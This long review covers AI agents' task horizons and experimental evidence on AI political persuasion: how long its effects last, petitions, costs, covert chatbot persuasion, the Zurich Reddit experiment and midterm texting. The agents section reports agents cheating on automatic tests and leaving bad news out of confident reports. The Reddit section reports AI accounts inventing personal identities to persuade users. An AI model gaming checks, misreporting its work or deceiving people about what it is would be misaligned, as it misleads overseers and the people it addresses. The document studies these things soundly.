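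The one-hour figure comes from Bloom, Broadley and colleagues (2025), who introduced the time horizon. In January 2026, the AXRP podcast episode *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026) put Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours 50 minutes. By November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on tasks with checkable answers. It also found that models usually matched or beat the skilled people tested on coding and optimization. Agents can now finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

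The figures are uncertain because METR has to estimate how long each task takes a person. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, calculates that a systematic error in these estimates could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. If the newest figure were wrong by that much, the real horizon would be between about 12 and 62 hours. Even 12 hours is longer than a normal working day. The rate of growth is more certain, because it changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis.

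### What agents still get wrong

An agent with a 27-hour horizon succeeds at tasks of that length about half the time, which isn't enough for most work that nobody will check. METR's tasks are also tidier than most jobs. They come with full instructions and a clear test of success, and someone new to the job can do them without knowing its history. METR reports that agents do worse on messier tasks. Their results also drop substantially when the work is judged as a whole instead of by automatic tests.

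OpenAI's experience with its own agents is similarly mixed. In September, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The November sequel, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), describes where performance remains uneven. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents completed 46 per cent of research tasks lasting two to four hours. They did well at checking on training runs but failed 75 per cent of complex coding tasks involving inference (running a trained model).

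These results are consistent, because tasks of the same length vary so much that an agent can finish some three-day tasks and still fail half of the three-hour ones. But someone who needs dependable results has to know in advance which tasks the agent can do.

Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks greatly exaggerate how well agents do real work. Naam estimated from benchmark scores that the best models in early September should have succeeded 80 per cent of the time on tasks lasting 26.7 hours. Data from the companies' own work implied that agents reached that success rate only on tasks lasting about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The benchmark estimate was 133 times the OpenAI figure and 177 times the Google one.

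The comparison probably overstates the gap. The 26.7-hour figure is an extrapolation from other benchmarks, not a METR measurement. When Naam compared the companies' data with estimates for the same models, the ratios fell to 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google. Naam also discusses the objection that some real assignments may be impossible. If a quarter of three-hour assignments were impossible, even a perfect agent would succeed on only 75 per cent of them, so its 80 per cent horizon would be below three hours. But these problems would have to be very large to account for a thirtyfold difference.

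Agents are also weaker at work that requires judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI and had its researchers score the designs. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the researchers considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. But models are improving here too. The best recent designs were rated "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

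Some failures are harder to notice because the agent appears to have succeeded. A model trained to pass automatic tests can sometimes do so by cheating, much as a model trained to win raters' approval can do so by misleading them. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) reports that automated monitoring of GPT-5's reasoning caught many cases of cheating. When METR measures time horizons, it checks for cheating with software and by hand, and several people review suspicious runs.

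An agent can also leave out bad news. For example, it might not mention that a missing file stopped it from doing part of the work. This can be worse than an obvious failure, because the person who assigned the task may use a result they would have rejected if they had known about the file.

This kind of failure makes a model's persuasiveness matter in its work as an agent. If a clear, confident report leads a manager to accept unfinished work, the agent has persuaded the manager of something false, even if it didn't plan to. More capable agents may produce fewer such reports, but their good record could also lead people to check their work less carefully.

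People still provide much of the direction. OpenAI says that its researchers set the priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. Some of this is a choice about who should be in control, so not all of it is evidence that agents would fail without human direction.

### Did persuasion come first?

Models could hold persuasive conversations well before they could complete long projects alone. In several studies, GPT-4 was about as persuasive as ordinary people, at a time when agents could usually manage only a few minutes' worth of skilled work. From then until 2025, models could generally persuade people but couldn't do much by themselves.

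However, this compares a short activity with a long one. By March 2025, the best model could complete about half of METR's one-hour tasks, so it presumably did better on ten-minute ones. Around the same time, models were roughly as persuasive as people in ten-minute conversations. Over similar lengths of time, then, persuasion had a much smaller lead over autonomous work, and perhaps none in software.

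Models reached expert level in the two abilities at around the same time. They beat debaters and canvassers in experiments that ended in May 2026, and METR reported six months later that they usually matched or beat skilled people at coding and optimization. METR didn't report when models overtook people, so the results don't establish which happened first. The contests also weren't equally demanding, because the debaters had to type to strangers, which isn't how they usually persuade people, while the programmers were doing something close to their normal work.

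Language models became persuasive before they could do long tasks unaided, but the gap has mostly closed for software work that a computer can check. It remains for messier jobs that depend on judgement and for tasks that must succeed nearly every time. A persuasive model can be useful without being that reliable, because it can fail with most people and still persuade enough of them.

Autonomous ability could also overtake persuasion. Agents' time horizons have been doubling about every 3.6 months, according to Kinniment and colleagues, while making a model ten times larger seems to add less than 2 points of persuasive effect. Better post-training may add more, but persuasion has a ceiling because someone who already agrees completely can't be moved further, and the length of task an agent can complete has no similar limit. Agents may therefore learn to run a six-month project before anyone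 has shown that they can persuade a determined opponent over six months of conversation.

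## Whether changed opinions last and lead to action

Most persuasion experiments measure people's opinions minutes after the conversation ends. But a change of opinion that fades before polling day won't change a vote, and people don't necessarily act on opinions that last. Until 2026, researchers had followed participants for only about two months after a conversation with AI and had rarely measured their behavior.

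### What remains months later

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted the people who had discussed policy with an AI, a crowd worker, a debater or a canvasser. About two-thirds of them, 2,782 people, rated the same policies again, mostly about ten months after their conversation. The table compares the results with an earlier follow-up from the 2025 British experiments.

| Persuader | Time until follow-up | Effect at once (points) | Effect later (points) |
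|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, in conversation | 1 month | 8.8 | 3.2 |
| GPT-4o, 200-word message | 1 month | 6.1 | 3.0 |
| Several AI models, in conversation | 5 to 10 months | 12.9 | 1.9 |
| Human persuaders, in conversation | 5 to 10 months | 7.3 | 0.4 |

The AI's remaining effect was 1.9 points, with a plausible range of 0.4 to 3.3, while the human persuaders' effect was no longer distinguishable from zero. The AI's lead over people had shrunk from 5.6 points to 1.5 but was still detectable. People who had talked to an AI were no more likely to return than those who had talked to a person, so differences in who returned probably don't explain the lead.

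About 14 per cent of the AI's original effect remained, compared with about 5 per cent of the humans' effect. The human figure is very uncertain, so this doesn't establish that opinions changed by AI last longer than those changed by humans.

Follow-ups conducted much sooner found that more of the effect remained. In a second set of conversations in the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found that 42 per cent remained after a month. Chen and colleagues found that over half remained after five weeks, for both the chatbot and the human video. The reduction in conspiracy beliefs that Costello and colleagues reported was still there at two months. How much remains may depend as much on the subject as on the time elapsed. People keep hearing both sides of a dispute about tax, but may never again hear anyone defend the conspiracy theory they gave up.

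Judging persuaders by their immediate effects can be misleading. Conversation with the AI was at first 2.9 points more persuasive than a one-page message written by it, but a month later the two were almost level. The estimates are imprecise enough that conversation could still have been a point or two ahead, but much of its initial advantage seems to have been temporary.

Evidence on election candidates is weaker. Vargiu and Nai report that about a third of the effect in the 2024 US experiment remained after a month, which they say counts against the view that such shifts are fleeting. The figure comes from *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* by Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), who measured how far people whose answers changed during the experiment kept to their new answers later. But answers also vary by chance. Someone whose real position is 60 might answer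 50 the first time and 60 both times afterwards, which looks like a 10-point shift that lasted. The researchers adjusted for people's first answers, but this doesn't fully solve the problem.

A direct comparison of the people assigned to the two opposing chatbots avoids it. It suggests that 26 per cent of the effect on candidate preference remained, but the true figure could be zero. The experiment was poorly suited to detecting such a small effect, so this isn't good evidence that the effect disappeared. People who had talked to the pro-Harris chatbot were still 3 percentage points more likely to say they would vote for Harris, but the pro-Trump chatbot had no such lasting effect.

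### Were participants just being polite?

People in an experiment can often guess which answer the researchers hope for, and some may give it to be helpful. To do that ten months later, they would have to remember which side the AI had taken and still want to please the researchers. The remaining 1.9 points are therefore good evidence that some people changed their minds. They also suggest that careless answering isn't the whole explanation, because random clicking wouldn't leave one group consistently closer to the AI's position.

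However, the follow-up gives little evidence about the 11 points that disappeared. Some could have been real changes of opinion that faded, and others politeness. Politeness alone wouldn't easily explain the AI's lead over people, since participants had the same reason to please either kind of partner and the researchers didn't tell them which they had.

How much the fading matters depends on the persuader's purpose. A campaign that talks to voters on the eve of an election needs the effect to last only a day. Regular contact might renew the effect, as Barnes argued. But Hackenburg and colleagues say researchers still need to test whether repeated conversations sustain it or add to it.

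### Signing real petitions

A changed opinion can also have an effect without lasting, if the person acts on it first. For example, a petition signature collected in March still counts in September, even if the signer has since changed their mind.

*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* reports two experiments with a total of 14,779 British adults. Participants chatted with a model such as GPT-4.1 or Grok 4 for an average of seven minutes. The model either discussed a neutral subject or tried to get them to sign a real petition, for example to protect trees, change the voting system or improve the lives of pigs on farms. Everyone then had the chance to sign, which meant going to a separate website, entering a name and email address, and agreeing to receive emails from the organization behind the petition. The researchers counted only people who completed every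 step.

The persuasive conversations raised the share of people who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment, in September 2025, and by 19.7 points in the second, in March 2026. The second experiment used some newer models and several strategies designed to prompt action, so the larger effect doesn't show how much the models themselves had improved.

These effects are as large as those in many earlier petition experiments, including some with face-to-face canvassers, although the earlier studies vary a lot. But neither experiment included human persuaders. Some of the effect may also have come from spending seven minutes on the cause, which the control group didn't do.

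The researchers found no sign that the versions of the AI that changed opinions most also collected the most signatures. The correlation was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and instructions in the first experiment, and 0.18 across eight strategies in the second. But the eight strategies all raised signing by between 16.2 and 23.7 points, and each estimate could be off by a few points, so even a moderate relationship would have been hard to detect.

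The results for factual information are stronger evidence, because the researchers assigned the strategies at random. In the first experiment, telling the model to give information about the issue raised support for the petition by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for other instructions. But both raised signing by about the same amount, 12 and 13 points. In the second experiment, information about the issue was among the best of the eight strategies for changing opinions and the worst for getting signatures.

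| Strategy in the second experiment | Rise in signing (points) |
|---|---|
| Let the model combine all the strategies | 23.7 |
| Help the person plan when, where and how to act | 21.2 |
| Lead the person from small verbal commitments to larger ones | 20.6 |
| Give facts and evidence about the issue | 16.2 |

The models' ability to supply facts quickly, which seems to explain much of their lead over debaters, may therefore be less useful for getting people to act. But even the weakest strategy had a large effect. The researchers suggest that the main difficulty for anyone using AI this way may be getting people to talk to it, rather than finding the right technique.

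### One donation, but not a second

The charity experiment did include human rivals, canvassers who had some advantages. Hackenburg and colleagues chose Save the Children because the canvassers' firm, AppcoUK, had raised money for it from 2016 to 2023. The researchers also limited the AI to facts about what donations achieve. Unlike facts about the issue, these show people why their own action would make a difference.

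People who talked to the AI gave 14.7 pence more of their £1 bonus than people who talked to a canvasser, with a plausible range of 11.3 to 18.1 pence. The share who gave anything was 6 percentage points higher with the AI, and among those who gave, people who had talked to the AI gave about 13 pence more. Participants also rated the AI above the canvassers on all seven kinds of influence they were asked about, such as stirring emotions and helping them plan to give. These ratings don't show which kinds of influence worked, because people who felt convinced may have rated everything highly.

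None of this detectably carried over to the second £1 that participants received months later, when the AI's lead over the canvassers was 1.4 pence, which could easily be chance. Persuasion that wins only one payment would disappoint a charity that depends on monthly gifts, but it may be enough for a swindler.

### Converting opponents and mobilising supporters

Political scientists distinguish between converting opponents (changing what they think) and mobilising supporters (getting people who already agree to act). In the petition experiments, the AI changed opinions mostly among people who didn't already support the petition, but it increased signing mostly among people who did. The researchers checked whether supporters' opinions had barely moved only because they were already at the top of the scale, and concluded that this didn't explain the pattern.

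This may be why effects on opinions and actions didn't go together. Suppose one person's support for a petition rises from 20 to 35 on a 100-point scale. An opinion survey would record a big change, but this person still opposes the petition and won't sign it. Another person's support stays at 85, so the survey would record no change, but this person signs because the conversation has turned a vague intention into a plan.

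Lin and colleagues found a similar division in the US presidential election. Their chatbots changed preferences mostly among opponents of the candidate they promoted, and raised voting intentions only among that candidate's supporters. Those supporters rated their likelihood of voting about 2 points higher, on a 100-point scale, than similar people who had talked to the rival candidate's chatbot. Vargiu and Nai conclude that chatbots are better at converting opponents than at mobilising supporters. But the typical supporter had already rated their likelihood of voting at 100, so it could not rise. Among less certain supporters, the difference was 4 or 5 points.

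The Canadian and Polish experiments are weaker evidence that chatbots can mobilise voters. In Canada, the chatbots had no clear overall effect on supporters' likelihood of voting, and in Poland only one candidate's supporters became more likely to vote. In all three countries, people became more likely to say they would vote for the chatbot's candidate, by 2 to 10 percentage points compared with people whose chatbot favoured the rival. These are stated intentions, and the researchers didn't observe anyone's vote.

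The distinction between converting opponents and mobilising supporters weakens part of the case that mass persuasion has small effects. Party loyalty makes opponents hard to convert, but it helps anyone who wants supporters to do more. Supporters are probably also more willing to spend ten minutes with a chatbot that argues for their side. Experiments in which canvassers failed to change people's choice of candidate are therefore weak evidence on whether AI could get supporters to attend a rally or donate. The sceptics have better evidence on turnout, because heavy advertising in 2020 barely raised it, even among people who leaned towards Biden. A chatbot might do better, because a conversation can help someone make a plan to vote in a way that advertising can't.

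Large changes in average opinion aren't good evidence that a model could get people to act on its behalf. A model that is mainly good at mobilizing people needs some who already sympathize with its cause. If nobody does, it has to convert people first and get them to act before the effect fades. But many harmful causes already have some sympathizers, and a few people may be enough to do serious damage. Studies that measure only the average change in opinion would miss a model's effect on these sympathizers.

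### How little the actions cost

Signing a petition took participants a little time and brought them some unwanted emails. Donors in the charity experiment gave away part of a £1 bonus from the study. By comparison, donors to Save the Children through AppcoUK's real fundraising gave an average of about £36.50.

The first petition experiment included a more tedious task, in which participants could click on the screen up to 100 times to raise 3 pence per click for the organization behind the petition. A persuasive conversation added only 2.3 clicks, worth about 7 pence, and the effect was no longer clear when the researchers left out a petition about child poverty. The conversations had a much larger effect on a choice that took almost no effort. At the end of the study, participants could leave the money they had raised with the organization or switch it to another charity, and those who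 had talked to the persuasive AI were 11.3 percentage points more likely to leave it.

This suggests that the AI's influence may shrink as actions become more demanding, though a single clicking task is weak evidence. None of these experiments tested whether a conversation could get someone to be vaccinated or set up a monthly donation. Testing that would show much more about the AI's influence on behaviour than another petition would.

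## What AI persuasion has achieved outside experiments

In almost all of these experiments, researchers recruited and paid the participants. A campaign using a persuasive chatbot would have to find its own audience. In 2025, Chen and colleagues tried to estimate what that would cost.

### The price of a persuaded voter

The survey experiments found chatbots about as persuasive as campaign videos. On tuition fees for undocumented immigrants, both raised support by about 13 percentage points at first, and about 5 points of that gain remained five weeks later. The cost calculation uses the 5-point effect.

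Chen and colleagues assumed that a YouTube advertisement would have only 1 per cent of the effect it had in the survey, the lowest guess from the twelve experts they asked. That effect would be 0.05 percentage points, or one person in 2,000. Campaign practitioners told them that 1,000 showings cost about $50 in the 2024 election. Persuading one voter would therefore take 2,000 showings and cost about $100.

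Chen and colleagues tried three ways of getting people to talk to a chatbot. They spent $199.74 on ads on Meta's platforms, which produced 55 conversations in which the person typed at least one message. Each conversation cost $3.68, including about 5 cents to run the model. Offering people $1 to chat lowered the cost to $2.64, and recruiting through Prolific lowered it to $2.39. They then assumed that the chatbot would keep its whole 5-point effect, so one conversation in 20 would persuade someone.

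The last column of the table is a recalculation that does not appear in their paper. It assumes that advertisements and chatbots both keep 14 per cent of their effect, which was the experts' median guess for advertisements.

| Method | Cost per showing or conversation | Cost per persuaded voter, as published | Recalculated at 14% for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube advertisement | $0.05 | $100 | $7 |
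| Chatbot, unpaid users from Meta | $3.68 | $74 | $526 |
| Chatbot, users from Meta paid $1 | $2.64 | $53 | $377 |
| Chatbot, users from Prolific | $2.39 | $48 | $341 |

The recalculation reverses the ranking. Simon cites the published estimates as a sign that persuasion has become very cheap, but they rely on one assumption that disfavours advertisements and another that favours chatbots. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both. They chose 1 per cent because real campaigns often have tiny effects and experts tend to overestimate them. That is reasonable, but the same caution could apply to chatbots.

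The experts were guessing about videos. A person who chooses to chat may pay more attention than one waiting for a video to end, so chatbots might keep more than 14 per cent of their effect. But even if chatbots kept all of it, advertisements would be cheaper as long as they kept more than about 2 per cent of theirs. The comparison also depends on the price of advertising, which is $2.70 to $8.10 per 1,000 showings in Google's own data. At those prices, an advertisement that kept only 1 per cent of its effect would persuade a voter for $5 to $16.

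The calculation may also overstate how well advertisements work. The 5-point effect after five weeks came from a three-minute video of a teacher, which the researchers chose because it had worked well before. They measured the effect of ordinary 30-to-60-second advertisements only immediately after people watched them. If that effect disappears within a week, as the effect of television advertisements did in one race for governor, showing an ordinary advertisement a month before an election would be a waste of money. Both calculations also count a change of opinion about tuition fees as a vote, although votes for candidates are much harder to change.

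Chen and colleagues conclude that advertisements are much easier than chatbots to use on a large scale. This is probably right, but their figures don't clearly show it, and it depends on the same uncertain assumption as the prices. A month of YouTube advertising could reach 42 million people and persuade 21,000 of them, while showing the Meta invitation to 130 million adults would produce about 1.1 million conversations and persuade 57,000. If both methods kept 14 per cent of their effect, however, YouTube would persuade about 294,000 people and the chatbot about 8,000.

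Few people in the trial on Meta accepted the invitation. Of the 8,253 who saw the advertisement offering $1, 73 (less than 1%) typed at least two messages.

### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

A company could try to persuade people without recruiting them by having a chatbot they already use slip political arguments into ordinary conversations. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026), published in November 2026, tested how well this works by randomly assigning 3,160 people to three groups. One group used a custom-built chatbot for eight weeks. Whenever a particular economic policy came up naturally, the chatbot argued against the person's initial view without revealing that this was its purpose. A second group used an unmodified chatbot, and a third used an unmodified chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

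| | Effect in standard deviations | Effect on a yes-or-no question about the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of covert persuasion | 0.034 | 1 percentage point |
| One open conversation | 0.36 | 21 percentage points |

On a 100-point scale with a standard deviation of 25, these effects would be about 0.9 points for the eight weeks of covert effort and 9 points for the open conversation. The open conversation was therefore about as persuasive as those in the British survey experiments, which shows that these participants could be persuaded.

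Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the risk to democracies, because a chatbot can't force its users into openly persuasive conversations. This experiment is the best evidence so far on what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes, and it counts against the idea that regular contact is enough to make a chatbot very influential. Barnes had expected people to come back to an AI before its effects wore off. Participants in this experiment could come back for eight weeks, and the effects hardly built up.

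The most likely reason is that the chatbot had few chances to persuade. Most people don't often discuss economic policy with a chatbot, and when they do, one that must stay inconspicuous can't list dozens of facts in a row. The measured effect of having such a chatbot therefore depends on both how often the subject came up and how persuasive the chatbot was each time. An operator could have the chatbot raise the subject itself, but users might then notice and leave.

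The estimate is also less precise than the contrast suggests. If the three groups were equal in size, each had about 1,050 people, and a simple comparison of two groups has a margin of error of nearly 0.09 standard deviations. Adjusting for people's earlier opinions would narrow that margin, but without the adjustment, the true effect of covert persuasion could be zero or as much as 0.12 standard deviations, a third of the effect of the open conversation. The open conversation probably also benefited from its timing, since it came at the end and much of its effect would likely fade within weeks.

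The experiment doesn't settle Altman's worry about a whole world talking to one model, because even a tiny average shift would matter in that scenario. Kalla's chatbot argued against whatever each person already believed, so it pushed supporters and opponents of the policy in opposite directions. A company that wanted a particular outcome would push everyone the same way, and nobody knows whether the average effect would then be larger or smaller. The experiment also doesn't cover an AI companion that someone has confided in for a year.

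### An unauthorised experiment on Reddit

From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly ran AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView to try to persuade people who hadn't agreed to any study. Users of this Reddit forum post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and can award a "delta" to a comment that changes their view.

*How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) describes the method and analyses the comments, which Reddit later allowed the forum's moderators to release. For each post, the system generated 16 possible replies, used a language model to judge them in a tournament, and published the winner after a random delay. Some replies were generic. For others, separate models first inferred the person's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics from their past posts. A third kind came from a version of GPT-4o that the researchers had fine-tuned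 on comments that earned deltas. The models needed little autonomy, because a fixed program handled everything except the writing and judging.

The researchers told the moderators about the study on 17 March 2025, after it had ended, and the moderators told the public on 26 April. Reddit's chief legal officer called the study "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". Reddit banned the accounts, the researchers' paper disappeared from the internet, and the principal investigator received a formal warning.

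The archive contains 1,532 comments from 33 accounts. The public totals ranged from 6 to 12 deltas per account. If that range covers all the accounts, they earned between 13 and 26 deltas per 100 comments. This suggests the models often persuaded people to at least acknowledge a change of mind, on a forum where human commenters compete to do the same. But the audience was unusually receptive, since everyone who posts there has asked for counterarguments. A delta can also mark a small concession, and nobody checked whether the change of mind lasted.

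Jaidka and Ahmed found that the AI accounts claimed an identity of their own, such as a profession, a nationality or a history of trauma, in 43 per cent of their comments. One said that it worked in tech and had met construction workers who explained social issues better than most political analysts. In 46 per cent of comments, the accounts referred to other people's identity or background, such as religion or age. They disagreed with the poster in nearly all their comments, but also conceded something in 73 per cent and appealed to outside sources in three-quarters. Compared with human commenters on the forum, they were more adversarial and relied more on citing sources than on personal experience.

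The invented identities are plainly deceptive, because a language model has no profession and hasn't met any construction workers. The evidence of psychological manipulation is weaker. In 44 per cent of the comments, Jaidka and Ahmed found cues that encourage people to rely on mental shortcuts, such as a vivid case that comes easily to mind, but honest people use vivid examples too. The archive also doesn't record which model or method produced each comment, so it can't be used to test whether the personal data or the false identities earned any extra deltas.

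### Texting voters in the 2026 midterms

In the 2026 US midterm elections, some campaigns used AI to try to start conversations with voters by text message. According to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026), these systems can hold thousands of conversations a day, record what voters care about and sometimes try to change their minds. One user was Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in heavily Republican West Virginia, who described himself as "personally pretty against AI" and said the decision to use it was probably the most complicated of his campaign.

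The AI usually doesn't have to win the voter's attention. In almost all cases a person writes and sends the first message, and the AI takes over if the voter replies, a Republican strategist explains in NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026). Most voters don't reply:

- One campaign reported that 1.7 per cent of the voters it targeted responded, according to Tadepalli. Of those, 10 to 20 per cent stayed engaged for an hour or more.
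- In Wisconsin's Supreme Court race, a group supporting Chris Taylor texted more than 1.1 million voters whom it had identified as undecided. It told Wisconsin Public Radio (WPR) that over 10,000 responded, or roughly 0.9 per cent.
- Vector Political, a company that sells AI texting, told NPR that 5 to 10 per cent of people respond, and that 10 to 20 per cent of those exchange ten or more texts. It also said that 2.5 million texts had led to 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, which is about one conversation for every 100 texts.

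Low reply rates can cancel out most of a chatbot's advantage in persuasiveness. The 10,000 conversations in Wisconsin would have won about 500 votes, or one for every 2,200 people texted, if each had the 5-point lasting effect that Chen and colleagues measured on tuition fees. That is close to the one in 2,000 that they pessimistically assumed for an advertisement. The real number of votes may well be lower, because some replies were probably complaints or questions from people who had already decided.

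AI texting can still be useful to campaigns because the texts are cheap, 500 votes can matter in a close race, and campaigns also want the information that voters give them. Vector Political's Marty Santalucia described the service to NPR mainly as a way of listening. A chatbot might also get supporters to vote or donate, which the petition and charity experiments suggest models are good at, but the reply rates don't measure whether that happened.

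The low rates probably have more to do with texting than with AI. Political texts have become so common that many voters have begun tuning them out, according to Campaigns & Elections' *A Startup Wants Voters to Text With an AI Agent*. A voter in Ohio told NPR that she received up to five a day and felt "super, super annoyed". The startup's representative said that some people are more willing to reply when they know they are texting with an AI, but called this evidence anecdotal.

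Some campaigners also worry about what the AI will say. Nathan Rifkin, who runs a texting company for progressive groups, told NPR that chatbots can give false information and that people can trick them into saying "some pretty horrific things". A voter can post a screenshot of such a conversation, and the words will seem to come from the candidate. One bad conversation among thousands can therefore damage a candidate's reputation, even though it would hardly affect the average in a survey experiment.

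Voters might resent a campaign for using AI, even if the AI makes no mistakes and changes their minds. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) point out in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* that most research measures changes of opinion among people who have to take part, and doesn't measure whether people consider such outreach legitimate.

### AI-made advertisements

Campaigns spent at least $187 million on advertisements made with AI in the midterms, according to Tadepalli, and Republicans accounted for about 90 per cent of that. The campaigns acknowledged that the advertisements weren't very effective.

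This spending provides little evidence about the kind of persuasion that experiments have measured, because an AI-made video can't answer a question or respond to an objection. It works like any other political advertisement, and AI mainly makes it cheaper or quicker to produce. Advertisements made by professionals already had small effects, so there was little reason to expect larger effects from AI-made ones.

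Telling viewers that a video was made with AI may hurt the campaign. FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* describes a study in which the foundation of a political consultants' association added AI disclaimers to real and fake videos. Voters were significantly more distrustful of videos with a disclaimer. In other research, AI labels on written arguments haven't made them less persuasive, but people may treat video differently because they expect it to show something that happened. Distrust also doesn't necessarily make a video less persuasive, since a viewer may distrust an attack ad but remember the attack.

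### Covert influence operations

Governments that run secret propaganda campaigns don't have to worry about disclaimers or a candidate's reputation. Since 2024, OpenAI has published reports on operations from Russia, China and Iran that used ChatGPT. The first report rated five operations on the Breakout Scale, which measures from 1 to 6 how far an operation spreads beyond its own accounts. None scored above 2, according to Tadepalli, which means none drew much engagement from real audiences. Many used ChatGPT to reply to their own posts because nobody else was replying.

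These operations could produce as much fluent text as they wanted but still failed to find readers. This is good evidence for Simon's view that attention is the main bottleneck, at least on social media, where an unknown account competes with millions of others.

OpenAI's reports can include only operations it has caught. An operation that posts identical slogans from a hundred new accounts is easier to catch than one that slowly builds ordinary-looking histories for a few accounts, so the reports probably overrepresent incompetent operations. Operators can also run an open model on their own computers, where OpenAI can't see them. The five operations in the first report used models from 2024 or earlier, mostly to write posts and comments, so they don't show what a newer model could do in private conversations.

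Commercial interests may use similar methods. Tadepalli cites an investigation by the Midas Project, a watchdog group, which found hundreds of fake accounts arguing that Nvidia should be allowed to sell chips to China. He doubts that a one-line comment from an unknown account has ever changed anyone's mind about export controls. He may be right, but fake accounts can also make an opinion look popular to politicians and journalists. Counting changed minds among ordinary readers would not capture that effect.

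### The argument from absence

Tadepalli argues from these cases that persuasion in a study doesn't translate into persuasion outside it. Every campaign and intelligence agency can now use technology that beats expert persuaders in experiments. If the experiments were a good guide to the real world, he reasons, the technology's effects should be visible by now, and he finds none.

He considers the midterm results the strongest evidence. He argues that if AI messages were changing minds, the side that used them most should have gained support late in the race, and polls would have missed part of that gain. Republicans did most of the spending on AI advertisements, so they should have beaten their polls. Instead, the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races.

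A four-point polling error is too large and has too many possible causes to show whether AI advertisements worked. Pollsters may have reached too few Democrats or misjudged who would vote. Undecided voters may have turned against the president's party for reasons unrelated to advertising. If AI advertisements gained Republicans half a point while these other causes lost them four and a half, the polls would still have underestimated Democrats by four points, even though the advertisements worked.

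Polls would also already count anyone whom AI had persuaded before the survey, so AI could change votes in September without making the November result differ from the polls. Campaigns that expect to lose may also be more willing to try new tools, which would make AI look less effective than it is. Parsi, for instance, used a chatbot while running as a Democrat in a state where Democrats had little chance of winning.

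More important, the spending figures are for advertisements, while the evidence that AI is more persuasive than people comes from conversations. Few voters had a persuasive conversation with a campaign's AI in 2026. One texting company, Convos, told NPR in July that it hoped to work with more than 100 campaigns that year and had reached about half that number. Companies also said many clients prefer to keep their use of AI secret. AI persuasion may be too new for its effects to show up in national results, even though the technology is available to everyone.

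Successful covert persuasion might go unnoticed. Tadepalli asks readers whether they have seen any effective AI persuasion online, and says he sees many bots on Twitter but no sign that they persuade anyone. However, the bots people recognize are mostly the unconvincing ones. On r/ChangeMyView, AI accounts argued with people for four months and earned deltas, which users award for changing their view. The public learned about the accounts only because the researchers disclosed the experiment, which an operator with worse intentions wouldn't have done.

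This doesn't mean that hidden persuasion is common. If any lack of evidence could be explained by saying that the persuaders are too good to be caught, nothing could count against the idea. The absence of known cases is stronger evidence against large effects than against small ones. If AI could win over most of the people it targeted, some campaign would probably have gained ten or twenty points with it, and rivals would have rushed to copy it. The absence of any such case is good evidence against that much persuasive power, at least in politics, but very weak evidence against an effect of one or two points, which could easily go unnoticed among everything else that happens in an election.

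Tadepalli also has a plausible explanation for why AI persuades people more in studies than outside them. Study participants have volunteered their attention and read long, detailed messages from a source they tend to trust, whereas a canvasser first has to get people to listen. He adds that people who agree to take part probably don't hold their beliefs very strongly. This is less convincing, because paid participants usually sign up for the money and often don't know the topic beforehand. His argument deliberately leaves out other routes to influence, such as an AI that controls what a platform recommends.

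### When voters ask the chatbot

A chatbot does not have to get voters to talk, as a canvasser does, when voters start the conversation themselves. About half of American adults use chatbots, and about 42 per cent of those users search for information with them, according to Pew Research Center figures in McQue (2026), *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*. Not all of those searches are political, but McQue reports that millions of Americans are turning to AI for election information. Chatbots have given them wrong facts about voting and recommended candidates.

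WTOP's *How AI is starting to influence political campaigns* (2026) reports that voters now ask candidates whether something ChatGPT said about them is true. Some campaigns use a service called Campsight to monitor answers from ChatGPT and Google's AI so that they can prepare for such questions. Campaigns also have an obvious reason to publish material in the hope that chatbots will repeat it. Voters who read it in a chatbot's answer might never learn that it came from a campaign.

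In Kalla's study, the chatbot had to wait for one policy to come up in conversations about other things. But a voter who types "who should I vote for?" has already raised the subject, wants an answer and may be undecided. The answer probably matters most where voters know least, such as in a judicial race or on a complicated ballot measure, because ordinary campaigning also works best there.

Many voters presumably also assume that the chatbot is neutral. PsyPost's *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?* raises a related doubt about Chen and colleagues' results, because people may have considered the AI more neutral in a scientific study than they would elsewhere. A campaign's chatbot would lose that advantage, but an assistant that someone has used for months to plan meals and check homework might keep it. An accidental slant in that assistant's answers could therefore be more persuasive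 than an open argument from a campaign.

DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), political scientists at Leiden University, tested how much perceived neutrality matters to AI persuasion. They had 2,144 Americans talk with ChatGPT, over three rounds, about an economic misconception they held. Some first read a short message saying that the AI was biased against their party. The warning reduced the persuasive effect by 28 per cent compared with a neutral message, and people who read it pushed back more. Politicians who accuse chatbots of bias could therefore weaken the chatbots' influence, including when the chatbots are right. But nearly three-quarters of the effect remained despite the warning, and most people who consult a chatbot never see one.

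Voters who ask a chatbot for advice also run a risk that doesn't depend on how persuasive it is. If it gives the wrong registration deadline and they don't check it, they may lose their vote, even if they were never in doubt about their choice.

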